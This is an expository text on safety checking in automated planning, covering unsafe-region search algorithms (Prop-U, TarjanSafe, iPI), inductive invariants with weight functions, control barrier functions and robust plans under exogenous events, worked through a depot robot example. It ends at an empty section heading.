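The robot that shuttles between D and L stays safe but never reaches its goal. *Planning with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) describes a search that rules out such policies. The search builds a policy one action at a time and keeps a list, called the frontier, of states that still need an action. Whenever a new action leads back to a state the policy already covers, the search checks whether the policy can still reach the frontier from that state. If it cannot, the robot would be stuck in a loop, so the search rejects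 the action. A stricter version rejects every loop and so finds only strong policies.

Another of Nau's methods first finds a policy that reaches the goal if all goes well, then deals with the outcomes that policy left out. In one version of his harbour example, moving an item out of a transit area can leave it in a place from which no plan leads to a gate, so the method bans that move. This leaves no plan from the transit area either, so the method also bans "deliver" at the parking area from which the item could get there. It finds another action, "back", at that parking area and needs no further bans. The method works backwards from dead ends in the same way that the calculation of V works backwards from fail states.

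### Spreading unsafety backwards

The table of rounds for the depot recalculates every state in every round, although most of them never change. Schmalz and Jain describe a faster method, Prop-U, adapted from an algorithm for reachability games. It works backwards from the fail states:

1. Put all fail states on a list of unsafe states to process.
2. Take a state off the list and find every action, in any state, that has it as a possible outcome. Mark each of those actions as unsafe.
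3. If all the actions of some state are now marked, that state is unsafe too, so add it to the list, unless it has been there before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The unsafe region consists of all the states that were ever on the list.

In the depot, the list starts with P. Processing P marks "slide" at S and "stay" at P. S has no other action, so it joins the list. Processing S marks "cross" at L, but L still has "back", so L does not join the list. The list is now empty, and the method stops after checking three of the ten actions.

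The method lists all the unsafe states and no others. Every state it adds is unsafe, because each action available there can lead to a state already shown to be unsafe. A state that never joins the list has at least one unmarked action, and none of that action's outcomes are on the list. An agent that starts there and always picks unmarked actions never reaches a fail state, so the state is safe.

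Let *m* be the number of actions, counted separately for each state, and *b* the largest number of outcomes of any action. Prop-U needs at most about *b* · *m* steps. Schmalz and Jain call this linear because *b* · *m* is also roughly the number of edges in the problem's graph. They think it unlikely that any method has a better worst case.

In practice Prop-U fails because there are far too many states. The problems in the experiments have up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70. If each of 80 variables can take 70 values, there are 70⁸⁰ states, a number with 148 digits. Even a fail condition as short as "this variable is zero" covers 70⁷⁹ states. Prop-U has to list all the fail states before its first backward step, and it runs out of memory while doing so.

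Schmalz and Jain also tried storing whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which represent a large set compactly if it has a regular pattern. The fail states fitted easily, but after a few backward steps the sets lost their regularity and the diagrams grew until they filled the memory too. Most of this computation goes into states the agent would never come near.

### Searching forwards from one state

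Often the question is only whether one particular state is safe, and a forward search may answer it without looking at most of the others. Jain and colleagues designed TarjanSafe for this purpose. It is a depth-first search, which follows one line of states as far as it can before trying another. At each state it takes the actions in turn and checks the possible outcomes of each, moving on to the next action as soon as one outcome proves unsafe. If no action is left, it records the state as unsafe.

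Suppose TarjanSafe starts on the ledge and tries "cross" first. One outcome is G, where the robot can stay forever, so the search records G as safe. The other is S, whose only action leads to the pit, so the search records S as unsafe and rejects "cross". It then tries "back", which leads to D, and from there follows "corridor" to C and "walk" to G. Because G is already recorded as safe, the search records C, D and L as safe too, without exploring K.

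When an outcome loops back to a state that the search is still examining, TarjanSafe provisionally accepts it, because going round a loop forever avoids failure. But the verdict may depend on the state at the start of the loop, which could still turn out to be unsafe. TarjanSafe therefore uses Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. It records a state as safe only after it has finished with the whole group, and then records only the state through which it entered the group.

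In the best case, the search picks a safe policy on its first attempt and visits each state of that policy once. No method can prove a policy safe with less work, because a proof has to confirm that none of those states is a fail state. The smallest safe policy from D covers two states, D and L, and the robot moves back and forth between them.

Schmalz and Jain found that the worst case is exponential. Their example has a start state, then *d* layers of two states each, then a final state that leads back to the start. Every state has one action, and in each layer its two outcomes are the two states of the next layer. There are no fail states, so every state is safe. But all the states belong to one loop, and TarjanSafe records nothing until it has finished with the start state. It therefore re-examines each state on every path that leads to it, and the number of paths doubles with each layer.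 Five layers give 12 states and 32 paths, while fifty give 102 states and about 10¹⁵ paths. Schmalz and Jain state the bound as 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of actions. This example has 2*d* + 2 actions, so it gives only about 2^(*m*/2), which is still impractical for large problems.

This weakness had not shown up in Jain and colleagues' own experiments. They compared TarjanSafe with value iteration, which recalculates V for all states, and with two search methods, LRTDP and LAO*, which update V only for states the search visits. Each run had 12 GB of memory and 30 minutes. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while still building the set of states. TarjanSafe was the most effective method overall and settled most states in a fraction of a second. LRTDP was slightly better on the hardest cases, which were proofs that a state is unsafe.

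### Repairing a policy until it is safe

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm is a form of policy iteration, an old technique that starts with some policy and keeps improving it. The simple version has four steps:

1. Set V to 1 for the fail states and 0 for all others, where 0 now means "not yet proved unsafe". Choose any policy to start with.
2. Go through the states that the policy can visit, taking later states before earlier ones, and update V for each with the min–max equation.
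3. If none of these states has the value 1, the policy is safe. If the initial state has the value 1, no safe policy exists. In either case, stop.
4. Otherwise build a new policy that takes, in each state, an action with the lowest known value. Return to step 2.

Suppose the first policy in the depot is "ledge, cross". It can visit D, L, G, S and P. The update gives S the value 1 and leaves L at 0 because of "back". The policy reaches unsafe states, so the algorithm builds a new one that takes "back" at L. At D, "corridor" and "ledge" both have the value 0. If the algorithm keeps "ledge", the second policy moves between D and L, reaches no unsafe state, and passes. Making the robot go to G requires a separate condition.

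Each unsuccessful pass proves at least one more state unsafe. An unsafe policy must at some point step from a state with value 0 to one with value 1. Since the policy always takes an action with the lowest value, every other action in that state also has value 1, and the next update raises the state to 1. With only *n* states, there can be at most *n* passes. Each pass takes about *b* · *m* steps, because it examines each state at most once. The layered example that defeats TarjanSafe needs a single pass.

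The improved version, iPI, builds and checks the policy in one traversal and abandons an action as soon as one of its outcomes proves unsafe. It also tries actions in a fixed order, because Schmalz and Jain found that comparing the actions' values took more time than it saved.

One traversal does not always find every unsafe state. Suppose a state A has two actions, one leading to X and one to Y. The only action at X leads either to Y or to a fail state, and the only action at Y leads back to X. The search goes from A to X and then to Y, reaches X again before it has finished examining it, and provisionally accepts Y. It then discovers the fail state and marks X as unsafe. Back at A, it tries Y, which it has already accepted, and stops, even though Y is unsafe because it leads to X. Because the traversal met an unsafe state, iPI runs again, this time with X marked from the beginning, and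 finds that Y and A are also unsafe.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of fail states | *b* · *m* |
| TarjanSafe | number of states in the smallest safe policy | exponential in *m* |
| iPI | number of states in the smallest safe policy | *b* · *m* · *n* |

All three can stop almost at once if the initial state soon proves unsafe.

### How the algorithms perform

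In their experiments, Schmalz and Jain trained neural networks as policies, then ran TarjanSafe and iPI to check whether states that these policies can visit were safe. A tester needs to know this to find a policy's faults, which are the decisions that can take it from a safe state into the unsafe region. Each run had 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory. The experiments did not include Prop-U because it ran out of memory.

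Most of the test problems were larger versions of those that Jain and colleagues had used. They included stacking blocks, transporting goods, controlling a pendulum or a bouncing ball, and driving a truck along a line without running off the end. Schmalz and Jain added one new problem, based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird moves up or down and each move may also carry it to the right. When the bird reaches the right-hand edge, it starts again at the left, so a safe policy has to keep steering it around the obstacles forever. As in the layered example, many paths lead through the same states and back to the start.

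Across all the problems, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast, and iPI classified almost every state as safe or unsafe within a second. Safe states usually had a short loop nearby that avoided failure, and proving a state unsafe rarely required a deep search. In Flappy Bird, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe on safe states, but the two did equally well on unsafe states because TarjanSafe can prove a state unsafe before exploring every path.

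The order in which iPI tried actions hardly mattered. Schmalz and Jain compared the order in the model, the order preferred by the learned policy and a random order. The model's order was fastest, but only because it needed no sorting or shuffling.

The results support using iPI over TarjanSafe, since iPI was never much slower and was sometimes far faster. They are weaker evidence of how often the difference will matter, because Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to expose TarjanSafe's weakness and the older problems did not show it. Schmalz and Jain call iPI the best current algorithm for this task, but they did not test it against planners such as PR2, a leading system for reaching goals under uncertain outcomes. PR2 could in principle solve the same problems after a conversion, but they left it out partly because their problems are written in a different modelling language, and translating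 between the two languages is still a research problem.

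## Checking single actions with a weight function

Prop-U, TarjanSafe and iPI all examine states, and large problems have far too many to examine. A planning domain usually has only a few types of action, and for some conditions examining those is enough.

### Proof by induction

An inductive proof, like the earlier ones for the depot, has two parts. For a condition I that has to hold throughout a domain, they are:

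1. I is true in the initial state.
2. For every state *s* where I is true, and every action *a* applicable in *s*, I is also true in γ(*s*, *a*).

A condition that passes both parts is an inductive invariant, and it is true in every reachable state.

Part 2 applies to every state where I is true, including states the agent can never reach. The prover therefore doesn't have to work out which states are reachable, which is often the hardest step. But some conditions that are true in every reachable state still fail part 2, because an action would make them false if taken in an unreachable state.

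There may still be too many states satisfying I to check each one. Bernardini and colleagues avoid this for conditions of the form "at most one of these facts is true", which planning researchers call mutual exclusion invariants. For such a condition, they can settle part 2 using only the action's preconditions and effects. They wanted to make planners faster, but some of the invariants they find are also safety conditions, such as the rule that two robots never occupy the same place.

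### Templates, instances and weights

The main example is Floortile, a competition domain in which robots move around a floor and paint its tiles. Its facts take the form robot-at(robot, tile), painted(tile, colour) and clear(tile), where clear means that the tile is unpainted and free to enter.

A template describes many sets of facts at once. It lists some types of fact and marks each argument as fixed or counted, with at most one counted argument in each type. The Floortile template uses all three types above. The tile is fixed, while the robot and the colour are counted. An instance of the template picks a particular object for each fixed argument, and the counted arguments then range over all objects. With two robots and the single colour black, the instance for tile 1 gives the set

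Z = {robot-at(robot 1, tile 1), robot-at(robot 2, tile 1), painted(tile 1, black), clear(tile 1)}.

The weight of the instance in a state *s* is the number of facts in Z that are true there:

*w*(*s*) = |*s* ∩ Z|.

The template is invariant if every instance has a weight of at most 1 in every state that a valid plan visits. For Floortile, this means no tile ever holds two robots or is both painted and occupied.

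If the template is invariant, planners can replace the facts in each set with one variable. With three tiles, two robots and one colour, there are 12 facts of these types and so 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Each tile has four of these facts, so its variable needs five values, one for each fact and one for "none of them". That leaves 5³ = 125 combinations.

### Strongly safe actions

An action *a* is strongly safe for the set Z if, for every state *s* where *a* is applicable,

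*w*(*s*) ≤ 1 implies *w*(γ(*s*, *a*)) ≤ 1.

"Safe" here means only that the action keeps the weight within its bound. A strongly safe action may still do harm.

The template is invariant if, for every instance, the initial state has a weight of at most 1 and every action is strongly safe. The proof is by induction, with "*w* ≤ 1" as the condition I. When all actions are instantaneous, it proves more than the definition of an invariant template requires, because the bound holds in every reachable state and not only on valid plans.

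To test an action, one can ignore all facts outside Z, since they do not affect the weight. Bernardini and colleagues sort actions by how many facts in Z they require to be true and how many they add:

| Class | Facts in Z required | Facts in Z added | Further condition | Strongly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 2 or more | any number | none | yes |
| Heavy | 0 or 1 | 2 or more | none | no |
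| Irrelevant | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | yes |
| Relevant, balanced | 1 | 1 | the action deletes the required fact, or the required fact is the one it adds | yes |
| Relevant, unbalanced | 1 | 1 | the action neither deletes nor adds the required fact | no |
| Relevant, bounded | 0 | 1 | the action adds, deletes or requires to be false every fact in Z | yes |
| Relevant, unbounded | 0 | 1 | the action does not mention some fact in Z | no |

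An "unreachable" action is applicable only when the weight is already 2 or more, so it cannot be the first to break the bound. An irrelevant action adds nothing from Z, so it cannot raise the weight. A balanced action requires one fact in Z and either replaces it with another or leaves it true. If the weight is at most 1 beforehand, the required fact must be the only true one in Z, so the weight afterwards is exactly 1.

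A bounded action requires no fact in Z, so the weight before it may be 0 or 1. If the weight is 0, the action adds one fact and raises it to 1. If the weight is 1, one fact in Z is already true. Because the action is applicable, it cannot require that fact to be false. It must therefore either delete that fact and add another, or add the same fact again, and in both cases the weight stays at 1.

Each class that fails has a counterexample state. A heavy action adds at least two facts at once. An unbalanced action leaves its required fact true and adds another. An unbounded action adds a fact without mentioning some other fact, which stays true if it was true before.

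Bernardini and colleagues illustrate the difference with Z = {*q*, *q*′, *q*″} and an action that adds *q* and deletes *q*′. If the action requires *q*′ to be true, it is balanced and turns {*q*′} into {*q*}. Without that precondition, it is unbounded because it does not mention *q*″, so applying it in {*q*″} produces {*q*, *q*″}, which has weight 2. Requiring *q*″ to be false would make this second version bounded and therefore strongly safe. If the action instead required *q*′ but did not delete it, it would be unbalanced and turn {*q*′} into {*q*, *q*′}.

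In the depot example, let Z contain the seven position facts. "Walk" requires at-C, deletes it and adds at-G, so it is balanced. "Corridor", "ledge", "shortcut", "back", "slide" and both outcomes of "cross" are also balanced. "Wait" and the two "stay" actions change nothing, so they are irrelevant if written without effects. Since the robot starts in exactly one place, these checks confirm the earlier result that it is never in two places at once. "Slide" also counts as strongly safe under these checks, although it drops the robot into the pit.

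A modeller can express a real hazard by choosing Z differently. Suppose the domain has a fact "on" that is true at the start and appears in no action, and let Z = {on, at-P}. The weight is then 1 outside the pit and 2 inside it, so the bound means "never in the pit". "Slide" adds at-P without mentioning "on", which makes it unbounded. The proof therefore fails, as it should, because the robot can reach the pit.

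Several actions may happen at the same time if none of them changes a fact that another requires or changes in the opposite direction. Taking them one after another gives the same final state, so if each action is strongly safe, the group is too.

The check can also be done once on the general description of an action, rather than separately for every combination of objects. Moving robot 1 to tile 5 has the same form as moving robot 2 to tile 9, so one check covers both. Bernardini and colleagues estimate the work for one template from the number of action descriptions, the size of the largest one and the number of fact types in the template. For Floortile, the estimate is about 170 elementary steps, however many tiles and robots there are.

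### From actions to sequences

A domain can satisfy the bound even if one of its actions could violate it in some state, because other actions may prevent that state from arising. Bernardini and colleagues therefore also define safety for sequences of actions.

A sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is individually safe if, for every run *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ that it can produce from any starting state,

*w*(*s*₀) ≤ 1 implies *w*(*s*ᵢ) ≤ 1 for every *i*.

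For a single action, this is the same as strong safety. If every action in a plan lies in some individually safe stretch of consecutive actions, the whole plan is individually safe, so a long plan can be checked in short pieces. The first stretch starts within the bound and so stays within it. The next stretch begins no later than where the first ends, so it also starts within the bound, and so on to the end of the plan.

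Part of an individually safe sequence may be unsafe on its own. Let Z = {*q*, *q*′}. Action *a*₁ adds *q*′, and action *a*₂ requires *q* to be false and changes nothing. Alone, *a*₁ is unbounded, since it would turn {*q*} into {*q*, *q*′}. But the sequence *a*₁, *a*₂ is individually safe, because it can be completed only if *q* is false when *a*₂ happens, and since *a*₁ does not change *q*, *q* must have been false from the start.

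The sequence becomes unsafe if we insert an action *b* that deletes *q*. From {*q*}, the sequence *a*₁, *b*, *a*₂ produces {*q*, *q*′}, then {*q*′}, and then {*q*′} again. All three actions are applicable, but the weight reaches 2 after *a*₁. Action *b* is irrelevant and can never raise the weight itself, but it allows *q* to be true at the start and false in time for *a*₂.

This matters because other actions can take place between any two steps of a real plan. Two stricter definitions deal with the problem:

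| Kind of sequence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Individually safe | no run that starts with a weight of at most 1 ever exceeds 1 |
| Safe | some state allows the whole sequence, and the sequence is individually safe up to each of its actions |
| Strongly safe | some state allows the whole sequence, and every action in it is strongly safe |

Every strongly safe sequence is safe, and every safe sequence is individually safe. The sequence *a*₁, *a*₂ is not safe, because it already fails after *a*₁. The requirement that some state allow the whole sequence also excludes sequences that are individually safe only because they can never run. For example, if *a*₁ makes a fact true that *a*₂ requires to be false, *a*₂ can never directly follow *a*₁. But an irrelevant action between them could delete the fact, make the sequence possible and let the weight reach 2.

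Bernardini and colleagues prove that a safe sequence of two actions stays safe when any irrelevant actions are inserted between them, unless the longer sequence cannot be executed. Their proof compares the longer run with a run of the original two actions. The shorter run starts without the facts that the inserted actions delete and the second action requires to be false. The shorter run's final weight is at most 1 because the original sequence is safe, and the longer run's final weight is no higher.

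### Actions that take time

In temporal planning, actions have durations and can overlap. Bernardini and colleagues treat each action as a sequence of its start, the conditions that must hold while it is under way, and its end.

In Floortile, a robot's move from tile *x* to tile *y* has the following parts:

- The start requires the robot to be at *x* and *y* to be clear, and it deletes both facts.
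- While the move is under way, *y* must be next to *x*.
- The end adds the facts that the robot is at *y* and that *x* is clear.

The weight for tile *y* is 1 before the move, because the tile is clear, 0 during the move, and 1 again when the robot arrives. The end part of the move has no preconditions and adds one fact about *y*, so it is unbounded on its own. If another robot were already at *y*, the move would end with two robots there. But the end can happen only after the start, which has removed the only true fact about *y*. The whole move is therefore safe, provided that nothing else adds a fact about *y* during the move.

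If the move deleted clear(*y*) at its end instead of at its start, two robots could set off for *y*, since both would find it clear. The first to arrive would delete clear(*y*) and occupy the tile, and the second would then arrive and raise the weight to 2. Each move is safe on its own, but the two cause a collision when they overlap. Bernardini and colleagues give an abstract example with the same pattern.

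Their simplest rule for excluding such overlaps has two conditions for each set Z:

1. Every lasting action that is not strongly safe has a start that requires exactly one fact in Z, deletes it and adds none, and the action as a whole is safe.
2. Every other action, including each part of a lasting action that is strongly safe, is irrelevant or balanced.

Once an action of the first kind has started, the weight is 0. Neither a second action of that kind nor a balanced action can then start, because each requires a true fact in Z. Only irrelevant actions can take place before the first action ends, and they do not affect the weight. Two actions of the first kind also cannot start at the same moment, because each would delete the fact that the other requires. Floortile meets both conditions, so its template is invariant.

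Conditions that must hold throughout an action can also help show that it is balanced. In a competition domain about hoists and crates, a hoist is either available or lifting a crate. The end of "drop" makes the hoist available and deletes the fact that it is lifting the crate. The end has no preconditions of its own, so it appears unbounded. But the hoist must be lifting the crate throughout "drop", and counting that condition as a precondition of the end makes the end balanced.

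This argument applies to one ending at a time, so Bernardini and colleagues need a further check for actions that end together. With Z = {*q*, *q*′}, suppose one action requires *q*′ to be false while it runs and adds *q* when it ends, and another requires *q* to be false while it runs and adds *q*′ when it ends. Either can end safely alone, but if they end at the same moment, the weight rises from 0 to 2.

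### Finding the right set of facts

Bernardini and colleagues' program searches for invariants by guessing, checking and repairing. It starts with templates that contain only one type of fact. If it cannot prove that a template is invariant, it tries to build new templates by adding another type of fact, then discards the original.

In Floortile, one of the program's first guesses is that no tile holds two robots. The set for tile *y* then contains only the facts robot-at(·, *y*). The end of a move to *y* adds one of these facts, but the set doesn't rule out another already being true, so the guess fails. The program then adds clear(*y*) to the set. The check now succeeds because the start of the move requires and deletes clear(*y*).

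If the larger set has a weight of at most 1, so does the smaller one, so proving the stronger claim, "at most one robot, and none if the tile is clear", also proves the original claim. The initial state must also satisfy the stronger claim. If it marked a tile as clear while a robot stood there, another robot could drive onto it.

Adding facts to the set does not help when an action is heavy or unbalanced, because the action already produces two true facts in the set and a larger set still contains both. The program discards such templates without trying to repair them.

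### Results on competition domains

Bernardini and colleagues tested the program on 35 versions of domains from the planning competitions of 2008, 2011 and 2014. They compared it with a simpler method that accepts only irrelevant and balanced actions. Their program found more invariants in 33 of the 35 versions, and in 18 of those the simpler method found none. Neither method found any in the other two, which were both versions of the TMS domain. The longest run took 1.81 seconds and most took less than a third of a second, on a laptop-class processor with 4 GB of memory.

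The effect on the size of the planning problem varied widely:

| Problem | Variables with one per fact | Variables with the simpler method | Variables with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog, problem 10 (2014) | 8,512 | 8,512 | 79 |
| Floortile, problem 20 (2014) | 154 | 154 | 34 |
| RTAM, problem 20 (2014) | 3,114 | 3,114 | 2,817 |
| TMS, problem 20 (2014) | 169,071 | 169,071 | 169,071 |

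Fewer variables often made planning faster. With Temporal Fast Downward, a planner for actions with durations, the search time fell from 174 seconds to 2 for one problem in the Mapanalyser domain, and from 95 seconds to 11 for one in Sokoban. The search became slower for some problems, rising from 23 seconds to 38 for one in TurnAndOpen and from 2.6 seconds to 13 for one in Satellite.

These experiments measure how useful the invariants are to planners. They do not show what share of the true invariants the program finds, because nobody had a complete list to compare against. Jussi Rintanen's algorithm usually finds a broader range of invariants, including ones about delays between events, because it works with individual facts and uses the initial state. Bernardini and colleagues report that Rintanen's algorithm took more than four hours in several of these domains, but they did not test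 the two programs side by side because they look for different kinds of invariants.

### Why a true invariant can fail the check

The classification of single actions is exact. If an action is not strongly safe, some state exists in which it raises the weight from at most 1 to 2 or more. The check for a whole domain is sufficient but not necessary, because that state may be unreachable. Bernardini and colleagues do not try to rule out unreachable states, since they consider a full analysis of reachability impractical.

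For example, suppose a lamp in the depot's corridor is on exactly when the robot is in the corridor, and the modeller gives "walk" the precondition "lamp on" instead of at-C. The action still deletes at-C and adds at-G, and the robot behaves as before. But "lamp on" is not a position fact, so "walk" now requires no fact in Z. It also does not mention at-D, so the check classifies it as unbounded. "Walk" would break the bound in a state where the robot is at the depot and the corridor lamp is on. No sequence of actions produces that state, so the robot is still never in two places, but the check can no longer prove this.

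A check can therefore fail because the condition is false, because the condition is true but the check is too weak, or because the model contains a mistake. A modelling mistake caused a failure in Rover, a domain about planetary exploration. Each rover has a store for samples that should be either full or empty, but the program did not find this invariant. Bernardini and colleagues traced the failure to an incorrectly modelled action called "drop". Because the program also identifies the action that caused a failure, a reviewer can use missing invariants to find mistakes in a model.

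### Barrier functions

Control engineers use a similar proof for machines whose state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed. They choose a function *h* that is at least 0 in the states they want to stay in and negative in all others. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the standard definition for a system that moves in discrete steps. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, for every state *s* with *h*(*s*) ≥ 0, some action leads to a state *s*′ with

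*h*(*s*′) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(*s*), where 0 < α ≤ 1.

The number α limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. Suppose a robot is 8 metres from the edge of a pit, and *h* is its distance from the edge in metres. With α = 0.5, the robot must be at least 4 metres away after one step, 2 after two steps and 1 after three. With α = 0.1, it must be at least 7.2 metres away after the first step. With α = 1, it may reach the edge in one step but not go over it.

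The proof that the system stays safe is again an induction. If *h*(*s*₀) ≥ 0 and every step satisfies the inequality, then after *k* steps

*h*(*s*ₖ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏ *h*(*s*₀) ≥ 0.

*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves a more general version of this result, in which the limit on each step need not be proportional to *h*. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the lower bound on *h* shrinks exponentially. The robot can therefore keep getting closer to the edge, but it cannot cross it as long as every step satisfies the inequality.

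The weight bound fits the same form if *h*(*s*) = 1 − *w*(*s*), since *h* is then at least 0 exactly when *w* is at most 1. Substituting this into the inequality gives

*w*(*s*′) ≤ α + (1 − α) *w*(*s*).

Because weights are whole numbers, the inequality allows only these next weights:

| Weight now | *h* now | Next weight with α = 1 | Next weight with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
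| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |

With α = 1, the first two rows are the condition for strong safety. Any α below 1, such as 0.5, forbids a step from weight 0 to weight 1. In Floortile, every move ends with such a step, so no robot could finish a move. An α below 1 makes sense for a distance, which can shrink gradually, but not for a weight, which has no values between 0 and 1.

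Strong safety places no requirement on the last two rows, where the bound is already broken. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* also applies its condition outside the safe set and shows that a system starting there converges towards the set. Applied to weights, this condition requires every permitted action to lower the weight by at least 1 until it is back within the bound. Measures of the distance to a safe state also rely on a number that must fall until the system is safe again.

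### Every action or one suitable action

Proving a template invariant from strong safety requires every action to keep the weight within its bound, whereas a control barrier function needs only one action in each safe state to satisfy its condition.

The case where the agent follows a fixed policy lies between these. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) requires the barrier inequality to hold at every state under the fixed policy, so there is no action left to choose. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) uses a similar definition for a system with no control input. Control theory has separate names for the resulting sets of states. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a set is control invariant if every state in it has some action that keeps the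 system inside the set, and forward invariant under a controller if that controller's actions always keep the system inside.

The difference is large even in the depot. When an action has several outcomes, as "cross" does, every outcome must stay inside the set.

| Actions that must stay inside the set | Largest set that excludes the pit | Agents that stay out of the pit |
|---|---|---|
| every applicable action | C, K, G | any agent that starts in the set, even one that acts at random |
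| the actions of the policy "corridor, walk" | D, C, G | an agent that starts in the set and follows this policy |
| at least one action in each state | D, C, K, L, G | an agent that starts in the set and always picks a suitable action |

For the policy, the table covers only states where the policy specifies an action, including G, where the action is "stay". D is missing from the first row because the robot can go from D to the ledge and then cross. The last row contains exactly the states outside the unsafe region.

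A proof that covers every action needs no assumption about how the robot chooses among them, so it remains valid if someone replaces the planner or gives the robot a new goal, as long as the actions stay the same and the new run starts within the bound. But the proof fails if even one action is dangerous, including an action that no sensible planner would use. A control barrier function can be used when some actions are dangerous, but it protects the robot only if something prevents the robot from taking them.

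## Distance to safe states when the world can change by itself

Suppose a gust of wind can push the depot robot off the ledge, L, and onto the slope, S. Planning researchers call a change that the robot neither causes nor can prevent an exogenous event. Chrpa and colleagues describe an event like an action, by its preconditions, delete effects and add effects. An event may occur whenever its preconditions are true, and the agent doesn't control whether it does.

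### A second meaning of "safe state"

Chrpa and colleagues assume that the agent and the environment take turns. The agent takes one action or none, and then any set of independent events may occur, including none. Two events are independent if neither deletes a fact that the other requires or adds. A planner could treat every possible set of events as one outcome of the preceding action and use FOND planning, but ten independent events would give each action 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes.

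They call a state safe if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end. Such a state is called "event-safe" here, because "safe" had a different meaning earlier. The windy ledge is outside the unsafe region, since the robot can step back to the depot on its next turn, but it is not event-safe, because a robot that stands still there may end up on the slope. The locked room, K, is not event-safe either, because it is already a dead end, even though nothing harmful happens in it.

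An agent in an event-safe state can wait indefinitely without reaching a dead end. Any event leads to another event-safe state, because if later events could cause a dead end from the new state, the original state would not have been event-safe. But waiting may not bring the agent closer to its goal. Chrpa and colleagues count a state as a dead end only if no combination of actions and events leads to the goal, so a robot that needs a stranger to open a door is not in a dead end.

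Few tasks allow an agent to stay in event-safe states all the time. In one of Chrpa and colleagues' two test domains, an autonomous underwater vehicle collects samples on a grid and must cross lanes where ships may run it over. In the other, based on an old computer game, an agent moves between solid platforms by crossing shrinking ones. A shrinking platform goes from large to medium to small and then disappears, killing anyone on it. It may later reappear at full size.

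### Plans that no event can disrupt

A plan is robust if the agent can carry out its actions in order and reach the goal whatever events occur. Let δ(*I*, π) be the set of all states that can result when the agent executes the action sequence π from the initial state *I* and events intervene. With *G* as the set of goal facts, π is robust if every action is applicable when its turn comes and

*G* ⊆ *s* for every *s* ∈ δ(*I*, π).

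Computing δ directly would mean following every combination of events. Chrpa and colleagues instead follow the single run *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ that would occur without events, and keep two sets of facts beside it. The set *p*₊ⁱ contains facts that events may have added by step *i*, and *p*₋ⁱ contains facts that they may have deleted. Both are empty at the start. After action *a*ᵢ, the events that might occur are

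Eⁱ = {*e* : pre(*e*) ⊆ ((*s*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ *p*₊ⁱ⁻¹) ∖ del(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ add(*a*ᵢ)},

and the two sets become

*p*₊ⁱ = (*p*₊ⁱ⁻¹ ∖ del(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ all facts added by events in Eⁱ,

*p*₋ⁱ = (*p*₋ⁱ⁻¹ ∖ add(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ all facts deleted by events in Eⁱ.

The plan passes if no action requires a fact that events may have deleted and no goal fact is in *p*₋ⁿ at the end.

Suppose the agent has to cross one large shrinking platform to get from solid ground to solid ground on the other side. After it steps on, the only event that can occur is that the platform shrinks from large to medium, which puts "medium" in *p*₊¹ and "large" in *p*₋¹. The next action, stepping off, requires only that the agent be on the platform, and no event can have deleted that fact. The platform may then become small, but the agent has left it, so the plan is robust.

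With three large platforms in a row, the same plan fails on the last one:

| Action | Possible sizes of the third platform afterwards | Can events have killed the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| step onto the first platform | large, medium | no |
| step onto the second | large, medium, small | no |
| step onto the third | large, medium, small, gone | yes |

The fourth action, stepping off, requires the agent to be on the third platform, and that fact is now in *p*₋³. A robust plan can cross at most two platforms. The first must be large or medium when the agent sets out, and the second must be large.

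The test is sound, meaning that every plan it accepts is robust. At step *i*, the true state always contains every fact in *s*ᵢ ∖ *p*₋ⁱ and no fact outside *s*ᵢ ∪ *p*₊ⁱ. The test uses the smaller set to decide whether an action is applicable and the larger set to decide whether an event is applicable, so it can overestimate the danger but not underestimate it.

The test is also incomplete: it rejects some robust plans. Suppose a ship two cells from the vehicle's route has fuel for only one move, so it can never reach the route. The test determines which events are possible from a set of facts that might be true, and it does not remove a fact from this set when an event deletes it. The fact "has fuel" therefore stays in the set after the first move, and the test treats a second move as possible.

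Chrpa and colleagues also translate the search for robust plans into classical planning, so that existing planners can find them. The translated problem alternates the agent's actions with an artificial action that applies the effects of all possible events at once. Any fact that both actions and events require gets two copies. Events can delete but not add the copy that actions use, and can add but not delete the copy that events use, which reproduces the two sets *p*₋ and *p*₊.

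### Limiting unsafe steps in a row

Because uncertainty grows with every turn, long robust plans seldom exist. Chrpa and colleagues therefore look for short robust plans that connect event-safe states. They call an action safe if it always ends in an event-safe state. For example, stepping onto a solid platform is safe, but stepping onto a shrinking one is not.

To keep the unsafe stretches short, they give the planner a budget of *d* unsafe actions, called the unsafeness limit. Each unsafe action uses up one unit, and a safe action restores the whole budget. A few extra facts are enough to represent the counter, so any classical planner can handle it. The full procedure is as follows:

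1. Look for a robust plan for the whole task, and execute it if there is one.
2. Otherwise ignore the events and look for an ordinary plan with *d* = 1, then *d* = 2, and so on up to some threshold.
3. Execute the longest opening part of the plan that passes the robustness test and is certain to end in an event-safe state.
4. If no opening part qualifies, look for a robust plan to the next event-safe state on the route and execute that. If none exists, wait one turn.
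5. Observe the new state and repeat from step 3 until the agent reaches the goal.

An agent that starts in an event-safe state is back in one after every round, although it may pass through unsafe states within a round. In one example, an underwater vehicle needs five steps to cross a ship's lane and the ship needs eight to get in the way, so the vehicle crosses. At a later crossing, the ship has had time to arrive, so the vehicle stops before the lane, sees where the ship is, and passes behind it, which is safe because the ship can only move forwards.

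### How often the agents survived

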